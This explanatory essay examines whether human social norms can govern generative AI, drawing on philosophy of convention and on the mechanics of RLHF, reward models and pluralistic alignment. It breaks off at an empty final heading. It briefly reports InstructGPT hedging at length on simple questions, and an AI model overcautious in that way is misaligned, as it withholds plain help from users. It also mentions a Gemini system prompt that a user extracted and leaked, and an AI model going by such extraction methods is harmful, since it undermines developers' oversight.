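# Can human social norms govern what generative AI produces?

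## What social norms are, and what it means to apply them to a machine

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, which answers typed questions in ordinary prose. Developers, platforms and lawmakers control what these programs produce largely by asking that the output meet standards people already apply to each other's speech and conduct, such as telling the truth, not insulting people, and not giving medical advice without the competence to do so. Applying these standards to a machine's output is called the *projection of norms*. Whether it can work depends partly on what norms are.

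A *social norm*, such as queuing, is a shared rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and expect disapproval if they break it. People who disapprove may punish the rule-breaker with a *sanction*, which can be anything from a frown to a fine. Habits, conventions and tastes that everybody happens to share look much like norms to an observer. Chatbots get their patterns from human writing, which contains all of these mixed together.

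### Regularities and conventions

A *regularity* is a pattern in what people say or do, whether or not anyone holds others to it. Everyone eats, sleeps and breathes, but these regularities are not even conventions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) points out. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a convention either. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri writes in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), that she brushes her teeth whatever she expects other people to do, but would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. An observer who only counted behaviour could miss this difference.

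David Lewis, an American philosopher, gave the best-known account of patterns that depend on expectation in his book *Convention* (1969). He started from what game theorists call a coordination problem, in which people can coordinate their actions in more than one way that benefits everyone. Suppose a phone call drops. If both people ring back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, they don't talk. Each would rather the other paid for the new call, but would sooner pay than not talk. A rule that the original caller rings back solves the problem, and so does a rule that the other person rings back.

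Lewis's definition concerns a population P whose members keep meeting a situation of type S. A regularity R in their behaviour is a convention if and only if, whenever S comes up:

1. all of them conform to R;
2. each expects the others to conform;
3. they have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. so long as at most one person is out of line, everyone wants full conformity to R;
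5. the same would be true of some rival regularity R′, which nobody could follow together with R.

All this must also be common knowledge in P, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth clause is there because conventions are arbitrary. Americans drive on the right, but driving on the left would work just as well if everyone else did. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow occasional exceptions. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls Lewis's account arguably still the received view, but argues that one person alone can have conventions with her own past and future selves.

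Lewis's five clauses do not include a requirement that anybody *ought* to conform, and the philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected to this. People may agree that guests should send a thank-you note after a dinner party even when hardly anyone still does, and Lewis has to deny that this is a convention. He had already offered a partial reply. Once a convention prevails, each person can see that the others expect and want her to conform, and that conforming serves her own ends too. So she ought to conform, and people who catch her failing to will tend to reproach or distrust her. Gilbert answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that this shows only a tendency. Rational agents could satisfy every clause and never criticise anyone, so if she is right, they could coordinate perfectly without any norm.

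### What turns a rule into a social norm

Bicchieri looks for social norms where interests conflict. A driver who keeps to the right serves herself by doing so, whereas someone who repays a favour or divides a cake evenly gives something up. Her definition again takes a rule R, a population P and a type of situation S, but now S is one where people's interests partly clash and cooperation would still leave everyone better off. R is a social norm in P if enough members of P know that R exists and applies to S, and prefer to conform to it *on condition that* they hold two beliefs:

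- an *empirical expectation*: enough people in P do conform to R in situations like S;
- a *normative expectation*: enough people in P expect me to conform, and perhaps will sanction me if I don't.

The word "perhaps" allows for people's different reasons for conforming. Some accept that others are entitled to expect it of them, while some need the prospect of reward or punishment.

A version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, shows how the conditional preference works. Two players, A and B, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's winnings in each of the four outcomes, then two rankings of those outcomes, one if she cares only about money and one if she follows a norm of cooperation.

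| Outcome | A's winnings | A's ranking, money only | A's ranking, norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | second | best |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | worst | worst |
| A defects, B cooperates | 4 | best | third |
| Both defect | 1 | third | second |

If A cares only about money, defecting is better for her whatever B does. If she follows the norm, her best choice is to cooperate if B cooperates and defect if B defects. In Bicchieri's terms, the norm has transformed a conflict into a coordination problem. The norm has this effect only while the expectations behind it last. Once A stops believing that enough people cooperate, she again considers only the money.

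A norm can therefore exist where nobody is seen obeying it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They also hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share. An observer would have counted few acts of repayment or sharing, yet norms of reciprocity explain the secrecy. Prohibitions are also hard to infer from behaviour alone, because people who never do something may be following a rule or may never have thought of doing it.

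Conditional preference also roughly distinguishes social norms from moral ones. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, observes that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "my fellow soldiers did it too" does not excuse an atrocity. In the same essay she imagines the last person alive coming across a broken chair. The chair still exists, but the norm of truth-telling does not, because nobody is left to believe in it or to hear the truth.

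### Why a preference is not yet a norm

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another. It can be private and need not involve any demand on others. Even a preference that everybody shares may not be a norm, because it may come without the expectations that a norm requires. Bicchieri gives an example from Oregon in the early 1970s, when researchers asked landlords whether they would rent a flat to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would, which a survey of preferences alone would have missed.

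People can also follow a norm they privately dislike. Bicchieri suggests that many women who wear a veil may dislike it, and may not think that anyone ought to wear one, while each believes that enough people expect it of her. Each may then take the others' compliance for sincere conviction and keep her doubts to herself, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* likewise notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

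The distinction between preferences and norms matters for generative AI because developers often collect human judgements by asking people which of two answers they like better. The choice records a preference, but it doesn't show whether the person was going by her own taste, what she thinks most people would choose, or what she thinks a good answer should do for the reader. Developers therefore can't tell from the choice alone whether it also records a norm.

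### Norms implicit in practice

Bicchieri defines norms in terms of beliefs and preferences, whereas the American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), starts from what people do to one another. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes his notion of a social norm as a rule that determines, implicitly or explicitly, whether an action is correct.

The word "implicitly" avoids two problems. If every correct action needed an explicit rule behind it, people would need a second rule for applying that rule correctly, then a third, without end. But if a norm were just whatever people regularly do, the whole group could never be wrong. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) raises a further problem with regularities, taken from Wittgenstein and Kripke, which is that no finite set of past uses determines what counts as continuing in the same way. Brandom therefore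 places norms in the practice itself, in which participants treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect, hold each other to commitments, grant entitlements, and sanction departures. Speakers of a language can do all this without being able to state any rules of grammar.

Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argued that Brandom's middle road fails to escape the dilemma, even as Brandom himself understands it. Still, part of Brandom's account matters for machines. A norm in his sense requires more than a pattern in what speakers produce, because somebody must also treat what they produce as right or wrong.

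### How a language model produces text

A language model is the program that generates a chatbot's answers. Given some opening text, it computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "You can stop taking those", the words "tablets" and "pills" might get similarly high probabilities and "umbrellas" almost none. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of human writing. A model that has learned only to predict text is a *base model*, and developers usually adjust it further to fit human judgements about its answers. The human writing was already full of norms, since people had corrected, edited and argued over it. Liapis and Panagopoulos hold that training registers this norm-shaped language statistically and is "not an acquisition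 of normativity". That is a philosophical position that measuring the text alone could not establish.

### One sentence, three speakers

Take the sentence "You can stop taking those tablets."

Suppose a friend gives advice about a medicine over coffee. Norms of honesty apply, and probably also a norm against advising on matters one knows nothing about. The listener and anyone else who hears the story enforce these norms. If the advice turns out badly, the listener may impose informal sanctions, such as demanding an explanation, reproaching the friend, or no longer asking her about medicines. If she guessed wrong in good faith, an apology may well be enough, partly because the listener knew she was no expert.

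When a doctor says it, the listener can also expect the doctor to know what the tablets are for, to have considered what may happen when the patient stops taking them, and to be speaking about this particular patient. Professional norms apply, and so do legal norms, which Bicchieri distinguishes from social norms by their explicit form and formal sanctions. Colleagues, employers, licensing bodies and courts can enforce these professional and legal norms. The patient may ask for reasons, get a second opinion, complain, or sue. She may also just stop taking the tablets. Doctors are held accountable for their advice so that patients need not check all of it.

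Now suppose the same words appear on a screen in reply to a typed question. It is unclear which norm applies. The doctor's may apply because the question was medical, or the friend's because the tone was chatty and nobody claimed a medical degree. Perhaps neither applies, and the right comparison is with a misprinted leaflet. Enforcement is just as unclear. The user can close the window, mark the answer as bad, warn other people, or complain to the company and try to hold it legally responsible. The company may lose money and change the model. One person will describe this as enforcing a norm against the chatbot, another as enforcing one against the company, and a third as fixing a faulty product.

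### Three claims inside the projection

Someone who wants a chatbot to meet human standards is usually relying on three assumptions together.

The *learning claim* is that developers can capture human norms in a model using data, ratings or written rules. For the tablets, this means a model could learn to produce the sentence when a competent adviser would say it, and otherwise to produce something else, such as a question about what they are for.

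The *authority claim* is that a system or its output can be answerable to a norm. If so, the bad advice violates a norm as well as having bad effects. A friend who asserts something makes herself answerable for its truth, and for the authority claim to hold, something similar must be true of the chatbot.

The *suitability claim* is that the standards that are right for human speakers are also right for machine output. For example, it implies that the right standard for a doctor's sentence about a patient's tablets is also right for a chatbot's sentence about them.

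Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If a model's advice about tablets always matches what careful doctors would say, the learning claim is true for that norm. But a well-edited dosage table might match the doctors too, and nobody supposes that the table has obligations, so the match doesn't settle whether the model has any.

A norm can also have authority over people before they learn it. Bicchieri remarks that people living abroad pick up local prohibitions slowly, by trial and error. A newcomer who doesn't know about a local rule against staring at passers-by still breaks it when she stares, and the locals may hold her to it. So if a norm can apply to a machine at all, the machine's poor grasp of it is not necessarily an excuse.

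Whether a standard suits a program is a separate question from whether the program is answerable to anyone and whether it can be trained to meet the standard. A hospital could judge a chatbot's sentences by the doctor's standard, much as an engineer checks a bolt against a drawing. That standard might be exactly right for the purpose even if the program were answerable to nobody, or if no training method could get it to comply. Conversely, a model might reproduce the norms of friendly talk flawlessly, and people might have good grounds for holding it to some standard, but friendly talk might still be the wrong standard for text that reaches a great many sick strangers.

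### What is in dispute

There is disagreement about how much of a norm a model can learn from text and ratings. One reason for optimism is that people constantly write down their corrections, complaints and reasons, which give a model far more evidence than behaviour alone. Sceptics can cite the Ik and the Oregon landlords, cases in which behaviour or stated preference would have misled anyone trying to infer what people expected of each other.

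People disagree about what makes something answerable to a social norm. If it must have beliefs about what others expect, or something to lose from their disapproval, then a chatbot may not be subject to norms, and only the people who build and sell it can break them. If it is enough that people treat its output as correct or incorrect and act accordingly, a chatbot may already be subject to norms. The definitions above do not settle this, because Lewis, Bicchieri and Brandom wrote them to explain dealings among people.

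Defenders of the projection say that human norms are suitable because readers bring to machine text the expectations they formed among human speakers, and these are the standards they understand and can enforce. Critics reply that these standards developed among people who can know their listener, face the consequences of a mistake and mean what they say. They doubt that a rule made for such speakers suits the sentence about the tablets when a program produced it.

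## How human judgements are built into a model's output

A base model given the question "Do I still need these tablets?" may answer it, or may add three more questions of the same kind, as if continuing a list of patients' questions. Developers turn the base model into a chatbot, called an *aligned model*, by training it further on human judgements. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that this program scores highly. Norms enter mainly through the comparisons, so the norms reflected in the chatbot's answers depend a good deal on who makes the comparisons and what instructions they are given.

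### Who compares the answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They collected example answers from the contractors for about 13,000 prompts (the texts that users type) and trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked between four and nine machine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs.

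The contractors who worked on InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI chose them partly for how well they recognised sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with its researchers. The researchers then wrote their instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical reading of the project, remarks that the human labour needed reinforcement, as the model did. InstructGPT tended to hedge at length on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility.

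To treat the rankings as evidence of norms, a developer has to assume that a comparison expresses a norm. There is something to be said for this. A contractor with written instructions isn't simply reporting her taste. She has some idea of what the other contractors do and what the researchers expect of her, which comes close to the two expectations in Bicchieri's definition. But the norm she follows may be a norm of the job, which need not hold among the people who will read the answers. (Some philosophers would not start from preferences at all, and look instead to the social role that the system fills.)

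The developer also has to assume that raters judge answers in the same context as users. OpenAI's contractors saw a prompt and inferred the intention behind it, without seeing where the answer would appear. A question about tablets might come from a patient, a pharmacist or a novelist, and a good answer for one could be a bad answer for another. At one stage OpenAI asked contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful, but it stopped because this took too much guesswork about how people would use the text. OpenAI also put helpfulness to the user first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same answer could be ranked differently under the two sets of instructions. These arrangements date from 2022, and OpenAI's current ones may well differ.

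### From choices to scores

The program that learns to predict the choices is a *reward model*. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r, the reward. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid turns any difference in reward into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. For each recorded comparison, the reward model's error is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). The error is about 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average error as small as possible.

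Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the chatbot that training ideally produces, so only the differences between rewards matter. This fits poorly with norms, which often separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. When someone compares two dangerous pieces of medical advice, one is still chosen as better, and the data do not record that a competent adviser would have given neither.

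Giving each answer a single score also assumes that ratings can be pooled. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pooling treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement presumably came from carelessness or ambiguity, and some may have come from different views of what a good answer is, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

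The scores captured more than personal quirks. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of the contractors, the models predicted the remaining fifth's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose data was used in training. But all the contractors had passed the same selection process, so the test shows little about how well the scores would fit anyone else.

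### From scores to a model

The developer next trains the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from where it started. The goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its base probability, averaged over the answers the new model gives. The number β (beta) sets how strongly the model is penalised for drifting from the base model. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the chatbot near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps it from giving one high-scoring answer every time. The "base model" in this formula has usually already learned to imitate example answers.

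The best possible model under this goal has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β)

To see why, we can divide these products by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and call the result the target. The goal then equals a constant minus β × KL(new model ‖ target). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the goal is highest when the new model equals the target. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, while aiming at the same optimum.

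This example uses invented numbers and assumes that only the listed replies are possible, the rewards are exactly as given, β is 1, and training reaches the optimum. Someone has asked whether she still needs her tablets.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Base × e^reward | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can stop taking those." | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| "Ask your doctor." | 0.29 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
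| "What are they for?" | 0.01 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| A reply the base model never gives | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The reply asking what the tablets are for becomes twelve times as common as before. The reckless reply still appears 41% of the time, even though, by the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer the question to it in 95% of comparisons. If β is 0.5 instead, the first three probabilities become about 0.10, 0.31 and 0.59. The developer therefore controls, by choosing β, how far the raters' judgement overrides the base model's tendencies.

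The last row stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the reward term by the base probability. A real language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has much the same effect. A reply with some base probability also keeps some probability after training, however low its reward, so this kind of training makes a forbidden answer rare but not impossible.

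### When raters disagree

In a second example, a user wants to turn down a wedding invitation. One answer advises giving the real reason, and the other advises a polite excuse. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the real reason and 40% the excuse, that the base model gives each answer half the time, and that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly. The difference in reward is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With β at 0.1, this difference is divided by 0.1, so the favoured answer becomes e^4.05, or about 58, times as likely as the other. The chatbot then recommends the real reason about 98% of the time. With β at 1, it would do so 60% of the time.

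Whether 98% is a distortion depends on why people disagreed. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A developer wants the model to be able to describe the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. If the 40% made a mistake, the training is meant to overrule them. If they come from families or countries where a polite excuse is considerate, the chatbot now follows one group's manners and almost never the other's.

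A β of 1 doesn't reliably preserve the split either. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the optimum distorts the split whenever the base model favours one answer, even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose the base model gives the real reason only 10% of the time in the wedding case. With β at 1, the aligned model gives it about 14% of the time, although most raters prefer it. They call the extreme case, in which one side's answer practically disappears, *preference collapse*. When they generated random pairs of answers with two small models, the base probability of one answer relative to the other was very often close to 0 or 1. They think differences in length may be part of the cause, since each added word lowers an answer's probability.

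When there are more than two answers, pooling raters' preferences works like an election. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines differing preferences by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer chosen at random. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven pairwise comparisons, blue six and green two, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best.

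According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems first reduce each split to a majority verdict. The ranking then follows a different rule, named after Copeland, which counts how many majority contests each option wins. In the colour example, blue beats both rivals by three to two, so reducing the splits to majorities, which looks like data cleaning, moves blue into first place.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to follow majorities among the defects that RLHF inherits from Borda. But there is a case for Borda here, because it favours answers that most people find tolerable over answers that some love and others hate, and a social norm also depends on what enough people accept. According to Halpern and colleagues, critics complain that the rule rewards blandness.

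A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not how strongly, and no voting rule can recover information that was never recorded. Strength matters because people disapprove of some breaches of norms far more than others. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each rater makes only one comparison, an indifferent population and a bitterly divided one can produce the same data, whereas two comparisons per rater would in theory often be enough to tell them apart. Because of cost, only one contractor labelled most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, so the data seldom showed directly when two people disagreed about the same pair.

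### Rules in words

Developers also state some rules explicitly. They can put a written rule before the user's question, include it in the training data, or use it to check the finished answer before the user sees it.

A *system prompt* is text that the developer places before whatever the user types. The model continues from both, so the system prompt changes the probabilities of its answers without further training. *Optimization Is Not All You Need* (Hua and Raley, 2026) prints one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which a user extracted and which circulated on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026. The prompt tells the model to "balance empathy with candor", to mirror the user's tone, and not to feign personal experiences or feelings.

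In *rule-guided feedback*, people write a rubric and a language model judges which of two answers fits it better. These judgements become training data, much as human ones do. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, Constitutional AI, in 2022. It now publishes a constitution for its model Claude, one of several codes of conduct that developers have issued.

An *output filter* checks text during or after generation and blocks what it identifies as forbidden. The simplest filters use lists of words. Hua and Raley describe commercial services that enforce content policies on their own servers, out of the user's reach. Unlike training on rewards, a filter can remove a possible answer altogether, but only if it identifies that answer as forbidden.

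Developers combine these instruments, and for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, they add automated checks. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 learned partly from rewards for answers that passed a test, such as a proof checker or a comparison with a known result. In mathematics and code, these checks replace much of the raters' judging. They are less useful for the wedding invitation, for which no such test exists.

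People can read, quote and object to an explicit rule, which they can't do with a norm of tact encoded in a reward model. But written rules still depend on judgement. "Balance empathy with candor" doesn't specify how much of each, so the balance depends on what the model absorbed in training, including other people's ratings. A further rule about balancing would need interpreting too, which is Brandom's regress. Halpern and colleagues make a related point about constitutions. Somebody has to choose among competing principles to write one, and it still leaves discretion when its principles conflict. People also can't object to a rule they haven't seen, and the Gemini prompt reached Hua and Raley through a leak.

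### The charge that alignment reweights an archive

Hua and Raley object to the whole procedure. Hua works at Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's raters, and Raley is in the English department at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They argue that alignment takes an archive of existing writing and makes some of it more likely and some less, according to what raters will accept, without creating a new standard of language. In their view, it then presents the raters' sensibilities as a universal measure of good output.

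The claim about the archive rests on the same formula as the tablets example. Hua and Raley stress that the penalty for drifting is lopsided, and some arithmetic supports this. With β at 1, a model that stops giving an answer with a base probability of 1% loses about 0.01 points of reward. A model that devotes half its output to an answer the base model gives once in a billion loses about 9.7 points. The penalty is therefore small when a model drops unusual expressions and very large when it takes up expressions missing from the archive.

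A model's training texts are a selection of human writing. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that a language model always models a particular variety of language, the one its training texts represent, even if nobody has identified that variety. They expect the model to work less well for people whose ways of writing are scarce in those texts. Ratings can only partly correct for this, because raters can't reward answers the model never gives them.

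Hua and Raley say that the labour market for raters favours educated, institutional, English-speaking norms. They draw on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described how schools and academies present the speech of dominant groups as simply correct. They argue that prejudice is harder to challenge in a reward score, which looks like mathematics, than in a schoolteacher, whom a pupil could accuse of class prejudice. Their example of what gets lost is a 2019 news story in which OpenAI's early model GPT-2 invented a herd of four-horned unicorns in the Andes. Given the same opening in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 replied that unicorns are mythological. They conclude that optimisation can measure how improbable a text is but can't distinguish an error from an invention.

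Hua and Raley's argument is partly convincing. Reweighting accurately describes the idealised optimum, and what Ouyang and colleagues report about their contractors fits the account of whose judgements count. But reweighting does not always favour common replies. In the tablets example, the rarest possible reply gained the most because the raters liked it. Whether alignment narrows a model's range depends on the rewards and on β. Hua and Raley cite measurements showing that preference tuning does reduce diversity in practice, and these support their argument better than the formula does.

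Hua and Raley's claim about error and invention is too strong as stated. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can give an imaginary animal a high score in a story and an imaginary court case a low score in an answer to a legal question. Hua and Raley reply that a judge trained on precedent can't recognise the deviation that will change the precedent. Human editors often miss it too, but a writer can argue with an editor. Hua and Raley note that much of what later became good style began as a fault that somebody successfully defended. A user who thinks a reward model has penalised something good has no comparable way to get the score changed.

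### Keeping disagreement visible

Defenders of alignment can answer that none of this requires a single score for everybody. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models on the preferences of particular groups, or giving more weight to raters from a minority when the text mainly affects that minority. They also doubted that any system could satisfy everyone at once. Work on *pluralistic alignment* has since tried to represent disagreement in the output.

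*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An *Overton-pluralistic* model, named after the range of opinions the public considers respectable, gives all the reasonable answers. Asked about the wedding invitation, it would explain the case for candour and the case for a polite excuse. A *steerable* model adopts whichever perspective the user or developer specifies, such as the manners of a particular country. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so it would suggest the excuse to about four users in ten.

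Overton pluralism comes closest to showing the disagreement to the user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary alignment may already produce a little of it, because long answers tend to mention several views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, went further by combining a main model with smaller models trained on particular communities and another model to merge their contributions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training one small model to present several perspectives without these additional models. Somebody still has to decide which perspectives count as reasonable, and that decision is itself a norm that not everyone will share.

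To achieve steerable pluralism, researchers have built reward models for individual users and methods that adapt a model to a group from a few examples. Both approaches respect the differences between groups, but each user may see only the answer that suits her own group. If so, the system's answers differ across groups, but no user sees the disagreement.

Xiao and colleagues offer a way to preserve proportions. They replace the penalty for drifting from the base model with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that the optimum matches the reward model's probabilities exactly. In tests on two models, with 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a practical version of the method cut the mismatch by 41% and 29% respectively, so more than half of it remained in each. Both models are far smaller than today's leading ones. At one setting, the larger model's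 average answer also grew from 131 to 256 tokens (the words and word-pieces that models work with). Even a perfect match would reproduce the misconceptions that Rafailov and colleagues want a model to avoid. And a user who asks once gets one answer, with no sign that another user might get the opposite.

Changing the voting rule doesn't necessarily help a minority. Halpern and colleagues describe *maximal lotteries*, a rule that chooses a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in the raters' comparisons. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the mixture includes all three. But when one answer beats every rival, it receives all the probability. Without a penalty for drifting, the rule would turn the 60 to 40 split over the wedding invitation into 100 to 0.

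It is also hard to tell whether a model has adopted the standard someone chose for it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed different organisations' decision policies, in both the process behind each decision and the result. In one domain, models reached similarly accurate results even though their processes differed widely in how well they matched the policy. A hospital that checked only a chatbot's answers about tablets could therefore approve a model that applies a different standard, and discover this when a patient asks something the check did not cover.

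## How closely models match human judgements of what is appropriate

Researchers test the learning claim mostly by having models predict what people do or find appropriate. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested whether training on human judgements improves such predictions by comparing 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. The aligned models predicted people's one-off decisions better, but the base models did much better in games where players had a history with their opponents.

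### Predicting what people do

Shapira and colleagues used 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In some games, players bargained over a sum of money or haggled over a price. In others, a buyer decided 20 times whether to trust a seller. The rest were matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously and their combined choices determine the payoffs. For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice, such as "accept" or "reject". They correlated these probabilities with what people had chosen. The table shows how many pairs each version won, excluding pairs whose predictions were unreliable or uniformly poor.

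| Task | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-off matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models' advantage in the repeated games grew with model size and hardly depended on how the researchers worded the prompts. It did depend on the history of play. In bargaining, aligned models did better in the first round, by 61 pairs to 32, but base models did better in the later rounds, by 82 to 4.

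Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment gives models a "normative bias". Raters reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so an aligned model learns to predict behaviour that people endorse and fails to predict the bluffing and retaliation that people actually engage in. Simulations of voters or consumers that use aligned models may therefore be idealised.

Shapira and colleagues measured how "normative" behaviour was by its closeness to Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the one-off games, the aligned models' predictions correlated with equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for the base models. But equilibrium can conflict with social norms. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma between players who care only about money, the equilibrium is for both to defect, which a norm of cooperation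 forbids. Such games are also common in textbooks, and the researchers acknowledge that alignment may simply reinforce textbook answers.

The repeated games arguably have more to do with social norms. Bicchieri's norm follower cooperates as long as enough others do, and a player who retaliates against a cheat is imposing a sanction. Shapira and colleagues treat reciprocity and retaliation as departures from norms, but people also use both to maintain norms. On that reading, alignment made the models worse at predicting an important part of how norms work. The result covers only publicly downloadable models, and the people in the games were playing against language models, without knowing this for certain.

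### Predicting what people find appropriate

Aligned models predict very well what people approve of, at least in the United States. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings and were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any of the 555 people had. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each had a smaller error than at least 98% of the people.

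This comparison favours the models, because they were estimating an average while the people were giving their own judgements. If half of a group rates an act 2 and the other half rates it 8, the average is 5. A model that answers 5 is closer to the average than anyone in the group, though nobody has made a mistake. Strimling and colleagues reply that someone who rates appropriateness is mainly reporting her impression of a shared standard, so her rating is an estimate too. The same research group later ran a fairer comparison in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), which asked 320 people to estimate the population's average as well. Six models still clearly did better than the average person.

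The models' mistakes may matter more than their average score. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people, who were probably thinking of hymns and prayers, rated it at 6.43. It rated mumbling at the cinema at 1.27, while people averaged 4.00, although mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk during a film. Strimling and colleagues found that when one model overrated or underrated a scenario, the others tended to err in the same direction. People's errors vary from person to person and largely cancel out when averaged, but pooling several models' estimates hardly helped in the later contest. A developer who uses one model to check another can therefore expect to miss some of the errors that both models make.

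Critics suspect that models recognise familiar sentences without grasping what makes an act wrong. Schröder and colleagues (2025) reworded 30 moral scenarios so that they looked much the same but meant something different, and found that the models' judgements no longer matched people's. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that many of the new sentences made little sense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They had people rate how confusing each scenario was, and wrote 72 rewordings of their own that varied the harm done, the help given, the victim's vulnerability and the actor's intention. Models matched human judgement better on scenarios that people found clear. This weakens the objection, but people could still judge the odd sentences, and a model with a firm grasp of the norms might be expected to judge them similarly.

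Dillion and colleagues also found that asking a model what share of people would choose each answer recovers the spread of opinion better than asking it for its own answer many times. So a model may contain information about disagreement that its ordinary answers don't show, such as the 60 to 40 split over the wedding invitation. But the model's estimates of its own error were poorly calibrated, so a user can't rely on a model's stated confidence to detect when it has misjudged a norm.

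### Differences between societies

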